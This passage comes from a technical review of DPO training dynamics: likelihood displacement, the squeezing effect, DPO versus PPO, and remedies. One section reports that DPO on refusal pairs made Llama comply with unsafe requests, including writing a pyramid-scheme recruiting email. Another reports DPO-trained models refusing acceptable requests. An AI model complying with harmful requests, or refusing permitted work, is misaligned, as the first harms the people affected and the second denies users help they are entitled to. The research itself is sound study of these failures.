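Stacking the rows gives a matrix $Q$ with far more columns than rows. A dataset of 100,000 pairs produces 100,000 rows. Each possible response needs a column, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ possible responses of just three tokens. The null space of $Q$ is the set of vectors $u$ with $Qu = 0$. Adding a nonzero $u$ to $v$ changes the model but leaves every margin unchanged, so the loss stays the same. Because $Q$ has so few rows, its null space has almost as many dimensions as $Q$ has columns.

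With one pair and three possible responses, $Q = (1, -1, 0)$. Its null space contains $(-1, -1, 0)$, which lowers the log-probabilities of both responses in the pair equally, and $(0, 0, 1)$, which raises the log-probability of the third response. Combining these changes so that the probabilities still sum to one moves probability from the pair to the third response without changing the loss.

Rafailov and colleagues' Proposition 1 states the general result. Infinitely many models minimize the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data, provided that two conditions hold:

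- some direction in the null space changes only responses that appear in the data
- every prompt has at least one response that does not appear in the data

The proof lowers some of the compared responses along such a direction, then gives the freed probability to responses outside the data.

Lowering all of a prompt's compared responses by the same amount always meets the null space condition, because each row has one +1 and one −1 for the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues consider this condition the harder one to meet and use contradictory labels to meet it. The labels aren't needed for that, but they matter because they give the DPO loss a minimum at a finite margin.

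Their example has one prompt, three possible responses and two labels. One rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. The total loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta h) - \log \sigma(-\beta h)$$

It is lowest at $h = 0$, where it equals 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, every model that also gives them equal probability reaches this minimum. The table also lists the KL divergence from a uniform reference model.

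| $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.405 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.386 | 0.059 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.386 | 0.987 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.386 (limit) | 1.099 |

The bottom row is a limit because the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are undefined at zero probability. The ties hold for any β. The KL penalty in RLHF would differ between these models.

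### When the preferred response can vanish too

Under the result from *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* described earlier, the preferred response can end up with a tiny probability, as long as the dispreferred response's probability goes to zero. The proof assumes that each response has its own parameter, that no response appears in more than one pair, and that the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

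Suppose the reference model gives each response in a pair a probability of 1%. One trained model raises the preferred response to 99% and cuts the dispreferred one to $10^{-20}$. Its margin is 46, and its loss at β = 0.1 is 0.01. A second trained model cuts the preferred response to one in a million and the dispreferred one to $10^{-40}$. It almost never generates the preferred response, yet its margin is 78 and its loss is 0.0004.

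The null-space argument holds the margins fixed, so it applies to any loss that depends only on margins, including IPO's. The degenerate minimizers exist because the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the preferred response's probability can fall by any finite factor as long as the dispreferred response's probability falls by a much larger one. IPO's finite target margin rules out these minimizers, but both probabilities can still fall together.

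The paper argues that its assumptions are close to practice, because most pairs have only one or a few labels and language models have far more parameters than a dataset has pairs. Without further regularization, it expects this kind of degeneration on typical preference data. That doesn't follow from the theorem, which describes where training could end and not where it goes. In the simplest version of the paper's setting, with a single pair and one logit per response, gradient descent moves away from the degenerate solutions. A small step raises the preferred response's logit by some amount $c$, lowers the dispreferred one's by $c$ and leaves all the others unchanged. The preferred response's log-probability then changes by

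$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx c\,\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

This is always positive, so the preferred response becomes more likely at every step. Training can move towards a degenerate solution here only if responses share parameters.

### One shared score per word

The same paper analyzes the simplest model with shared parameters, a bag-of-words model. The model assigns one score $\theta_i$ to each token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and draws every token from that distribution, ignoring order and context. For two responses of equal length, the margin's gradient is the difference in their token counts. Training therefore raises the scores of tokens more frequent in the preferred response and lowers the scores of tokens more frequent in the dispreferred one. Tokens that appear equally often in both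 keep their scores.

For example, a model with a vocabulary of five words might be trained to prefer "the food was great" to "the food was bad". All scores start at zero. Training raises the score of "great" to $\tau$ and lowers that of "bad" to $-\tau$.

| $\tau$ | Loss at β = 0.1 | "the food was great" | "the food was bad" | "great great great great" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
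| 1 | 0.598 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.06% | 0.001% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.371 | 0.0005% | below 0.000001% | 81% |

The preferred response's probability rises slightly at first, then collapses, while the loss falls throughout. "Great" becomes more likely at every position in the response, including those where the preferred response has "the", "food" and "was". The paper proves that, in general, an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls during training, and probability moves to responses that repeat whichever token most favors the preferred response. The decline is faster when the two responses are similar, so stopping early enough for similar pairs leaves the model undertrained on pairs that differ more.

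Unlike the bag-of-words model, a transformer computes a separate distribution for each context, so it can learn to write "great" after "the food was" without making the word more likely at the start of the sentence. The bag-of-words result shows that gradient descent can lead to repetitive text when parameters are shared, but not how often this happens in a language model.

### A tree with one preference

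Rafailov and colleagues tested a small neural network on a task where they could compute the probability of every possible response. The network makes three choices in a row, each from three options, which gives 27 possible responses. It is recurrent, so it processes a response one step at a time and uses the same weights at every step.

One experiment first trained a network on three demonstration sequences, then on a single preference between two of them, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the preference pair, concentrated on a few of them. The probability of the sequences in the pair could also fall a long way. The pattern was similar at all three values of β.

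In one DPO run, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, but three repetitions gave noisy results that differed from one another. Rafailov and colleagues see this as a sign that the loss has many solutions, which is plausible. But a single preference is an extreme case, and the sequences have no meaning, so the experiment can't show whether the ones that gained probability were any good.

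### DPO against PPO

RLHF should do better on unseen responses if its KL penalty makes a difference in practice. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) argues that it does. Its Theorem 4.1 states that the models PPO can reach by maximizing a learned reward are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. In the paper's example, the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and $y_3$ zero, and $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ in the only labeled comparison. A model that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, but PPO cannot produce it because the optimal RLHF model gives zero probability to any response the reference model never writes.

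This argument works only if $y_3$ starts with a probability of exactly zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, and the equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability. If $y_3$ started at 0.001, a reward model trained on the same label could score it highly, since the label gives no information about $y_3$, and PPO could then favor it too. The case for PPO therefore has to rest on evidence from actual training.

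Xu and colleagues built a small test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where each prompt had one best response and the preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of several unseen responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but PPO kept their probability low and found the best response for each prompt. Xu and colleagues credit this to the KL penalty.

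They then trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of response pairs with labels for helpfulness and safety. The starting model had been trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the SafeRLHF responses were unlike its own. The table gives the share of safe answers and a helpfulness score relative to a model that the dataset's creators released. Each row marked with a plus adds a change to the row above it.

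| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca model before preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| + SFT on safe SafeRLHF responses before DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| + removing pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| + removing pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own responses, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

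Changing either the model or the data to bring the two closer together helped. For the four rounds, Xu and colleagues sampled new responses from the SFT model, labeled them with a reward model, and updated the reference model after each round. These results fit the explanation that DPO goes wrong on responses far from its data. But the evidence is indirect, because SFT on safe responses also teaches safety directly, and removing pairs changes which behavior the labels reward.

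The worst outcome was in competitive programming, where Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset. After one epoch of DPO, the model solved none of the test problems and wrote many "meaningless code snippets". The SFT model had solved 15.2% of the problems, and the PPO model solved 22.4%. DPO on the model's own programs solved only 3.2%, so fresh samples alone did not fix the failure.

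PPO had an advantage in this comparison because its reward came from actual test results, so it had no learned reward model to exploit. It also needed careful tuning. On APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the pass rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, and three adjustments then raised it to 44.4%. The DPO collapse is real, but both the training setup and the loss may have contributed to it.

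### The squeezing effect

Gradient descent tends to send the lost probability to tokens that are already likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and derive it from the softmax. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of one token, $y^-$, in a single context, and suppose it can change each token's logit $z_i$ freely. A step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

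$$\Delta z_{y^-} = -\eta\,\big(1 - \pi(y^-)\big), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, \pi(i) \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

Every other token's logit goes up in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest token gets the biggest boost. After normalization, and for a small step, another token gains probability only if

$$\pi(i) + \pi(y^-) > \sum_j \pi(j)^2$$

The right-hand side is large when a few tokens have most of the probability, which is true in most contexts for a trained language model. If $y^-$ is also unlikely, perhaps only the top token exceeds the threshold.

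In this example, four words could come next. The table shows two cases of a large step ($\eta = 2$), one that lowers the probability of the least likely word and one that lowers the probability of the most likely word.

| Next word | Start | After pushing down "zebra" | After pushing down "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.700 | 0.874 | 0.480 |
| a | 0.200 | 0.092 | 0.373 |
| this | 0.090 | 0.033 | 0.135 |
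| zebra | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

Pushing down "zebra", which had a probability of only 0.01, raises the probability of "the" by 0.174. Nearly all of that gain comes from "a" and "this", which the update did not target. Pushing down "the" instead spreads its probability over all the other words.

The source of the dispreferred responses therefore matters. Responses sampled from the model itself tend to be fairly likely, whereas responses from another model or a person often contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability. DPO's weight does not correct for this, because it starts at one half however unlikely the dispreferred response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives" and argues that DPO's weight often fails to reduce their gradient enough.

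The derivation covers only the downward push on the dispreferred response, but DPO also pushes the preferred response up. Where the two responses first differ, both pushes act on the same softmax, so their effects on the other tokens' logits cancel and only the logits of the two differing tokens change. After that position, the responses have different contexts, so the downward push on the dispreferred response's tokens has no matching upward push. Squeezing can then occur in those contexts and spread to similar ones through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the two pushes and the token-by-token structure complicate the effect in practice. Changes in the hidden embedding also matter because, according to Razin and colleagues' analysis, the geometry of the output vectors helps determine which tokens gain probability.

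### What happens to the most likely tokens

Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with up to 1.8 billion. They ran SFT and then DPO on 5,000 examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, and various unrelated texts. None of these gained probability during DPO. Rephrasings of the preferred response lost probability more slowly than those of the dispreferred one, so the preference carried over to similar wording.

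To find out where the probability went, the researchers fed the model each preferred response one token at a time and recorded the probability of the most likely next token at every position. Over eight epochs of DPO, the summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63. If the responses averaged 100 tokens, the typical probability of the top token would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53. By comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves from about −130 to −90.

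This is good evidence that DPO concentrated the models' predictions more on their top choices, but weaker evidence about what the models would write. The model predicts each top token from the preferred response so far, not from its own earlier top tokens, so together these tokens don't form a text that it would produce by itself. Eight epochs is also a long run for DPO. The researchers tracked only a few kinds of response, a tiny sample of the possible ones, so some sound answers could have gained probability unnoticed.

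Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing could explain why language models sometimes repeat the same phrases. As predictions become more peaked, a model that has started to repeat itself is less likely to sample a different continuation. The measured log-probabilities show that predictions become more peaked, but they don't measure repetition directly.

They also tried to weaken the effect by running SFT on the dispreferred responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely text. As predicted, other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO. The top tokens' log-probability dropped at first, then rose more slowly than in the ordinary run. They used ChatGPT and Claude to compare the resulting answers with those from ordinary training.

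| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model whose SFT data included the worse answers started slightly behind the other and then overtook it. This intervention is stronger evidence for the theory than the log-probabilities are, although the extra SFT data may have helped in other ways. The two judges' estimates of the benefit also differ considerably.

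*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and derives a score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

### Unseen answers and broken ones

A response can be missing from the preference data and still be a good answer. Researchers often describe any shift of probability to such missing responses as out-of-distribution drift, whether or not it harms the model. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, with "The capital is Canberra" preferred to "The capital is Sydney". Moving probability to "It's Canberra" does no harm, but moving it to "Canberra Canberra Canberra" makes the model worse. Razin and colleagues show that probability can also move to a response with the opposite meaning. The DPO loss on the pair can be the same in all three cases.

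Some probability also needs to move to unseen answers. When both responses in a pair come from a weaker model, the best answer is probably neither of them, and a model that kept all its probability on the pair could not improve on the data. Rafailov and colleagues accept that some extrapolation may be needed to reach the best model and that too much can be harmful.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, after DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers in 53% of cases and the SFT model's in 16%, so any probability that moved to unseen text cannot have gone mainly to nonsense. On CodeContests, the same method produced programs that solved none of the problems. Displaced probability may do less harm in dialogue because a prompt has many acceptable replies, whereas a few wrong tokens can break a program.

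## When does a falling likelihood do harm?

A fall in the preferred response's likelihood does harm when the lost probability moves to worse answers. Some decline is normal in a standard DPO run, and models often improve while it happens. But in a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO training meant only to make a model refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate on them from three quarters to a third.

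### Why some decline is expected

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that the usual way of preparing a model for DPO makes an average decline almost unavoidable. They start from the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

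This is just the definition of the KL divergence with the ratio turned upside down, so the average log-ratio falls below zero as soon as the two models differ. (The KL penalty in RLHF uses the trained model's samples instead.)

Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The log-ratios are +0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. Their average, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, falls from 0 to −0.09 even though the first answer has become more likely.

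The argument reaches the preferred responses through SFT. If trainers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, its samples should resemble them, and the average log-ratio of the preferred responses should be close to the same negative number. How close depends on how well SFT worked. Writing $p$ for the distribution that the preferred responses come from, simple algebra gives

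$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

After perfect SFT, the first term is zero, and any change to the model lowers the average. After partial or no SFT, the first term is positive, and the preferred responses can gain up to that amount. In the example, if raters always preferred the first answer, the average over preferred responses would be +0.34.

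Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, with and without SFT first. With SFT, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and the preferred responses' implicit reward stayed above zero. In a robot bin-picking task, they used a related method, contrastive preference learning, and saw implicit rewards fall after SFT and rise without it.

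The argument's result concerns an average and depends on how the reference model was prepared, so *MaPPO* (2025) overstates it in saying that DPO inevitably lowers the preferred response's likelihood. The likelihood can also fall without SFT, as in the single-prompt experiments described earlier, where Llama-3-8B's preferred token lost most of its probability at some point in training.

On-policy data lead to a similar result with no SFT at all. If both responses in every pair are samples from the reference model, the preferred and dispreferred log-ratios together average minus the KL divergence, at least over fresh samples. They differ by the margin, so with $\bar h$ as the average margin,

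$$\text{average preferred log-ratio} = \frac{\bar h}{2} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The preferred responses gain on average only if the margin is more than twice the divergence.

These formulas predict the direction of the change but not which other responses become more likely. Rafailov and colleagues warn that lowering the likelihood of all the data in favor of "extrapolated responses" could cause overfitting.

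### Win rate against preferred likelihood

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a falling likelihood hurts performance. For their summarization runs with DPO, IPO and SLiC, they plotted the win rate against the square root of the average fall in the preferred log-ratio on held-out pairs. As the preferred responses became less likely, the win rate first rose and then dropped. They conclude that a falling likelihood need not be a problem and is even necessary for improvement.

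The word "necessary" is stronger than the experiment supports. In the standard pipeline, which includes SFT on the preferred responses, almost any later change to the model lowers their likelihood, so the fall mainly measures how far the model has moved. The plot would look the same whether the fall itself caused the later damage or something else that grows with distance did. The plot does show that a moderate fall is no reason to stop training.

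Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied the same relationship on general chat data and larger models. They trained the 7B and 35B versions of Cohere's Command R, both already instruction-tuned, with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's. For each method, they tried six values of its main setting and trained for at most one epoch. The two datasets were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and a private set of over 100,000 pairs that included multilingual conversation, code, safety and tool use.

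They measured likelihood as the average log-probability per token of held-out preferred responses, without subtracting the reference model's value. To measure quality, they had the models answer 433 prompts and used a private reward model to compare the answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other models. The win probability for each prompt was the sigmoid of the difference in reward.

The best models were usually in the middle of the range for both preferred likelihood and the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses. None had the highest likelihood or the widest gap. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps often coincided with a falling win probability after about 1,000 steps. A curve with one bend fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability with 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. These figures are weaker evidence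 than they look, because an extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat and checkpoints from the same run aren't independent. Response length does not seem to explain the pattern. Its correlation with preferred likelihood was −0.11 for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 35B model, and neither was statistically significant.

Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to diversity. Within each method, models that assigned lower likelihood to preferred responses used a wider variety of phrases across prompts. Beyond some point, the extra variety consisted of irrelevant or nonsensical tokens. They also found that adding an SFT term to DPO had little effect on quality when it had little effect on likelihood, and that the term could raise likelihood too far.

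### Two warning signs

A trainer needs to know when the decline in likelihood stops being useful. Shi and colleagues propose monitoring two measures of the model's ten most likely next tokens. The first is the entropy of their probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is high when the probabilities are similar and low when one token dominates.

With DPO and IPO, entropy first rose and then fell, often starting to fall when win probability peaked. A made-up example with four possible tokens shows why entropy can start falling while the preferred token keeps losing probability.

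| Preferred token | Other three tokens | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 |

In the first two rows, the model moves from one favored token to several equally likely ones. By the last row, it favors a different token. The first and last rows have the same entropy, so we learn little from a single entropy value unless we also know whether entropy is rising or falling. The late phase resembles Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect.

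The other warning sign is a fall in the combined probability of the ten tokens. It appeared with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising while quality declined. The model was spreading probability over many unlikely tokens, which makes its output more random and can cause it to switch languages mid-answer.

Both signs take little compute and don't require a judge. Shi and colleagues suggest using them to stop training early or to adjust the strength of an SFT term during a run. But the evidence comes from two models made by one company, with one private reward model as judge. Some tasks also need a broad distribution, such as picking a random number, so no single entropy threshold will suit every use.

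### Training a model to refuse

To tell whether displacement is benign or catastrophic, as defined earlier, we have to judge responses that appear in neither half of the pair. This is difficult in open conversation, where probability can spread over many answers of varying quality. Razin and colleagues therefore chose a task with two easily distinguished outcomes, in which a model shown an unsafe request either refuses or complies.

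They started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, and used prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and they treated refusals as preferred. If both or neither of the responses were refusals, a reward model called PairRM picked the preferred one. They trained on 85% of the prompts and held out the rest.

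Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. In one such pair for Llama, the prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. The preferred response declined to write "an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme", the dispreferred one said it couldn't help with a pyramid scheme, and both then offered other help. After DPO, Llama wrote the requested email.

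On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. The preferred responses' log-probability fell by an average of 48 for Llama and 59 for Gemma. A fall of 48 makes a response about $10^{21}$ times less likely, which is a large change even when spread over all its tokens.

A trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop, because the training data contained no examples meant to make the model more helpful. Using PairRM to choose between similar responses does not seem to explain it either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results.

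The pairs also came from the model itself, so a decline in the average log-ratio was expected from the argument above, but that did not make the decline harmless.

### Three remedies compared

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the damage. The first added an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the preferred response's probability. The second replaced the model's own responses with SORRY-Bench's "gold" responses, which came from a varied set of models and had human labels. The third kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which measure how similar the two responses in a pair are.

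The table shows the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability over three runs. The refusal column describes the DPO runs.

| Training | Refusal rate with DPO | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | fell sharply | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| Original pairs + SFT term | did not fall | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| Gold pairs | did not fall | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 |
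| Lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | rose by more than with the SFT term | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred responses became much less likely with filtering and more likely with the SFT term. Ranking the two remedies by preferred likelihood would therefore put them in the wrong order. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that a falling log-probability alone does not identify a harmful run, although the harmful run also had the largest fall.

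IPO had the same problem on the original pairs, and filtering reduced it, as it had with DPO. Despite its finite target margin, IPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses even more than DPO did.

Filtering worked mainly because of which pairs it kept. Training on far fewer pairs might make refusal rates drop less, but it would not by itself make them rise. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so removing high-scoring pairs left mostly pairs that contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall, as they did on the full dataset.

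In this task, a trainer could have found the useful pairs without CHES, since the judge had already labeled every response. CHES would be more valuable where no such labels exist. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering discards pairs of similar responses entirely, although these pairs may still contain useful information about which answer is better.

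### Does the result hold for other models?

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the refusal experiment in 2025 or 2026 on a model larger than Llama-3-8B. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but their example of displacement producing unsafe answers is the original one from Gemma-2B-IT. The best evidence of catastrophic displacement in a realistic task therefore comes from two fairly small models.

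Larger models could be less vulnerable if they represent different refusals more distinctly. They could also be more vulnerable if they almost always refuse unsafe requests, because they would then produce two refusals for almost every prompt, the kind of pair that caused problems here. Neither possibility has been tested directly.

*Suan* (2026), a recent safety study, found the opposite effect on refusals when preferred likelihood fell sharply. It compares its own method with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, a safety-focused variant. Training Gemma-2 with DPO or SafeDPO made the preferred responses much less likely. Across the study's models, both methods earned top scores for harmlessness, but the models refused too many acceptable requests and gave lower-quality answers. IPO caused little over-refusal and kept the models helpful, but made them only slightly safer. At β = 0.01, DPO's safety and quality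 both broke down.

*Suan* attributes over-refusal and the loss of quality to unbounded drift from the reference model. The comparison is consistent with that explanation but does not isolate the cause, because the methods differ in more than how much they lower the preferred likelihood. Together with Razin and colleagues' result, the comparison does show that displacement does not always make models less safe, since refusals can go up or down while the preferred responses lose probability.

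### Tasks with few correct answers

Likelihood displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics and programming than in dialogue. When a question has one correct answer, any probability lost by correct solutions goes to wrong ones.

Long solutions add a further problem, because each step must be right. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets the whole solution right 82% of the time. Lowering the success rate per step to 97% cuts this to 54%. A change too small to notice in conversation could therefore cause many failures in mathematics. Some displacement is still harmless, since a correct solution can be worded in many ways, but changes to the numbers, operations and logical steps can introduce errors.

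Shi and colleagues found a related difference between factual questions and open-ended prompts. They tested their models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 7,993 from TriviaQA, scoring answers by word overlap with the reference answers. Models that gave the preferred responses higher likelihood scored better on both datasets, but the best open-ended answers came from models in the middle of the likelihood range. Scores from GPT-4o were higher than the overlap scores but followed a similar trend, so differences in wording don't fully explain the result. A fall in likelihood that improves open-ended answers can therefore coincide with worse factual recall.

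Performance on exact tasks can fall even when the preferred responses keep their probability. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using length-normalized DPO with an SFT term and eight random seeds. The SFT term kept the preferred responses' log-probability nearly flat, and over 96% of the margin's growth came from the dispreferred responses becoming less likely. Yuan then tested the trained models on three tasks with 160 items each.

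| Task | Required output | Training pairs for this task | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in correct answer's log-prob. per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | three fields in a fixed format | none | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Tool call | a function name and its arguments | 171 | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Routing | one of five labels | none | −30 | −1.47 |

For a routing label of five tokens, a loss of 1.47 per token makes the correct label about 1,600 times less likely. The preferred likelihood on the training pairs could not show this drop, since those pairs contained no routing answers. Most of them trained the model to prefer long, detailed answers to shortened ones with the numbers and dates removed, whereas routing requires a bare label. Yuan suggests that this mismatch in format explains which task was harmed most, but three tasks are too few to establish it. There was also no run without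 the SFT term, and training changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters, so the size of the loss may be different in ordinary DPO runs.

### What decides between benign and harmful displacement

Whether a model gets better or worse depends on the quality of the responses that gain probability compared with those that lose it. Let $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the quality of the preferred and dispreferred responses, and let $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ be the probability each one loses. If the responses that gain this probability have average quality $\bar q$, the model's average quality on the prompt changes by

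$$\Delta Q = \delta_w\,(\bar q - q_w) + \delta_l\,(\bar q - q_l)$$

If the responses that gain probability are worse than the preferred response, the term for the preferred response is negative. The term for the dispreferred response can outweigh it, so a model can improve while its preferred responses become less likely.

The refusal experiment makes a useful example, with a quality of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. Suppose each response in a pair loses 0.1 of probability and other responses only gain. (A single long response has far less probability than this, so the numbers stand for groups of nearly identical answers.)

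| Share of lost probability that goes to other refusals | Change in refusal rate, two refusals in the pair | Change in refusal rate, one refusal preferred to one compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | +10 points |
| 75% | −5 points | +5 points |
| 50% | −10 points | 0 |
| 25% | −15 points | −5 points |

If both responses in a pair are refusals and both lose probability, the refusal rate cannot rise, even if all the lost probability goes to other refusals. If one is a refusal and the other is a compliant answer, the refusal rate rises as long as more than half of the lost probability goes to refusals. This would explain why training on Razin and colleagues' filtered data made the models safer even though the preferred responses kept losing probability.

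The calculation leaves out how training on a pair changes the probability of responses outside it. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two compliant answers, refusal rates fell much as they had on the full dataset. By the calculation's reasoning, this could not happen, because any probability those answers lost could only go to refusals or to other compliant answers. Training must therefore have taken probability from refusals that were not in the pairs, which is possible because the same parameters determine the probability of every response.

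The same calculation explains why a falling likelihood does more harm in mathematics than in conversation. If most of the probability goes to wrong solutions, $\bar q$ is close to zero, and taking probability from a correct solution loses nearly all the value it contributed. In conversation, $\bar q$ may be close to $q_w$, so the preferred response can lose probability with little harm. $\bar q$ can also change during training. Shi and colleagues' runs suggest that the first responses to gain probability are often reasonable alternatives, while later gains go to increasingly poor ones.

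Neither the DPO loss nor the preferred response's log-probability contains $\bar q$. To estimate it, a trainer has to sample answers from the model during training and judge them, including answers to tasks that the preference data do not cover.

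## Which added terms keep the preferred response likely?

DPO's loss pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred response down with equal weight. Most attempts to keep the preferred response likely retain this loss but change the balance, either by strengthening the upward push or by weakening the downward one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out how far the balance has to shift. As before, let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities. Any loss that depends only on these two log-probabilities moves the parameters in the direction

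$$d_w\, a - d_l\, b$$

where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the weights of the two pushes. In DPO both weights are $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, so their ratio is 1. It is also 1 in IPO.

Repeating the earlier calculation with unequal weights shows when a small step on one pair neither lowers the preferred response's probability nor raises the dispreferred one's:

$$\kappa\,\frac{\lVert b\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\frac{\lVert b\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

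Here κ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is usually positive. Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses lose probability below the band and gain it above. In the earlier example, with gradients of length 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875, so DPO's ratio of 1 is slightly too low. At a cosine of 0.95, the band shrinks to 1.43–1.58. Because the band differs from pair to pair, a single fixed weight will fall outside it for many pairs.

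### A penalty below the reference probability

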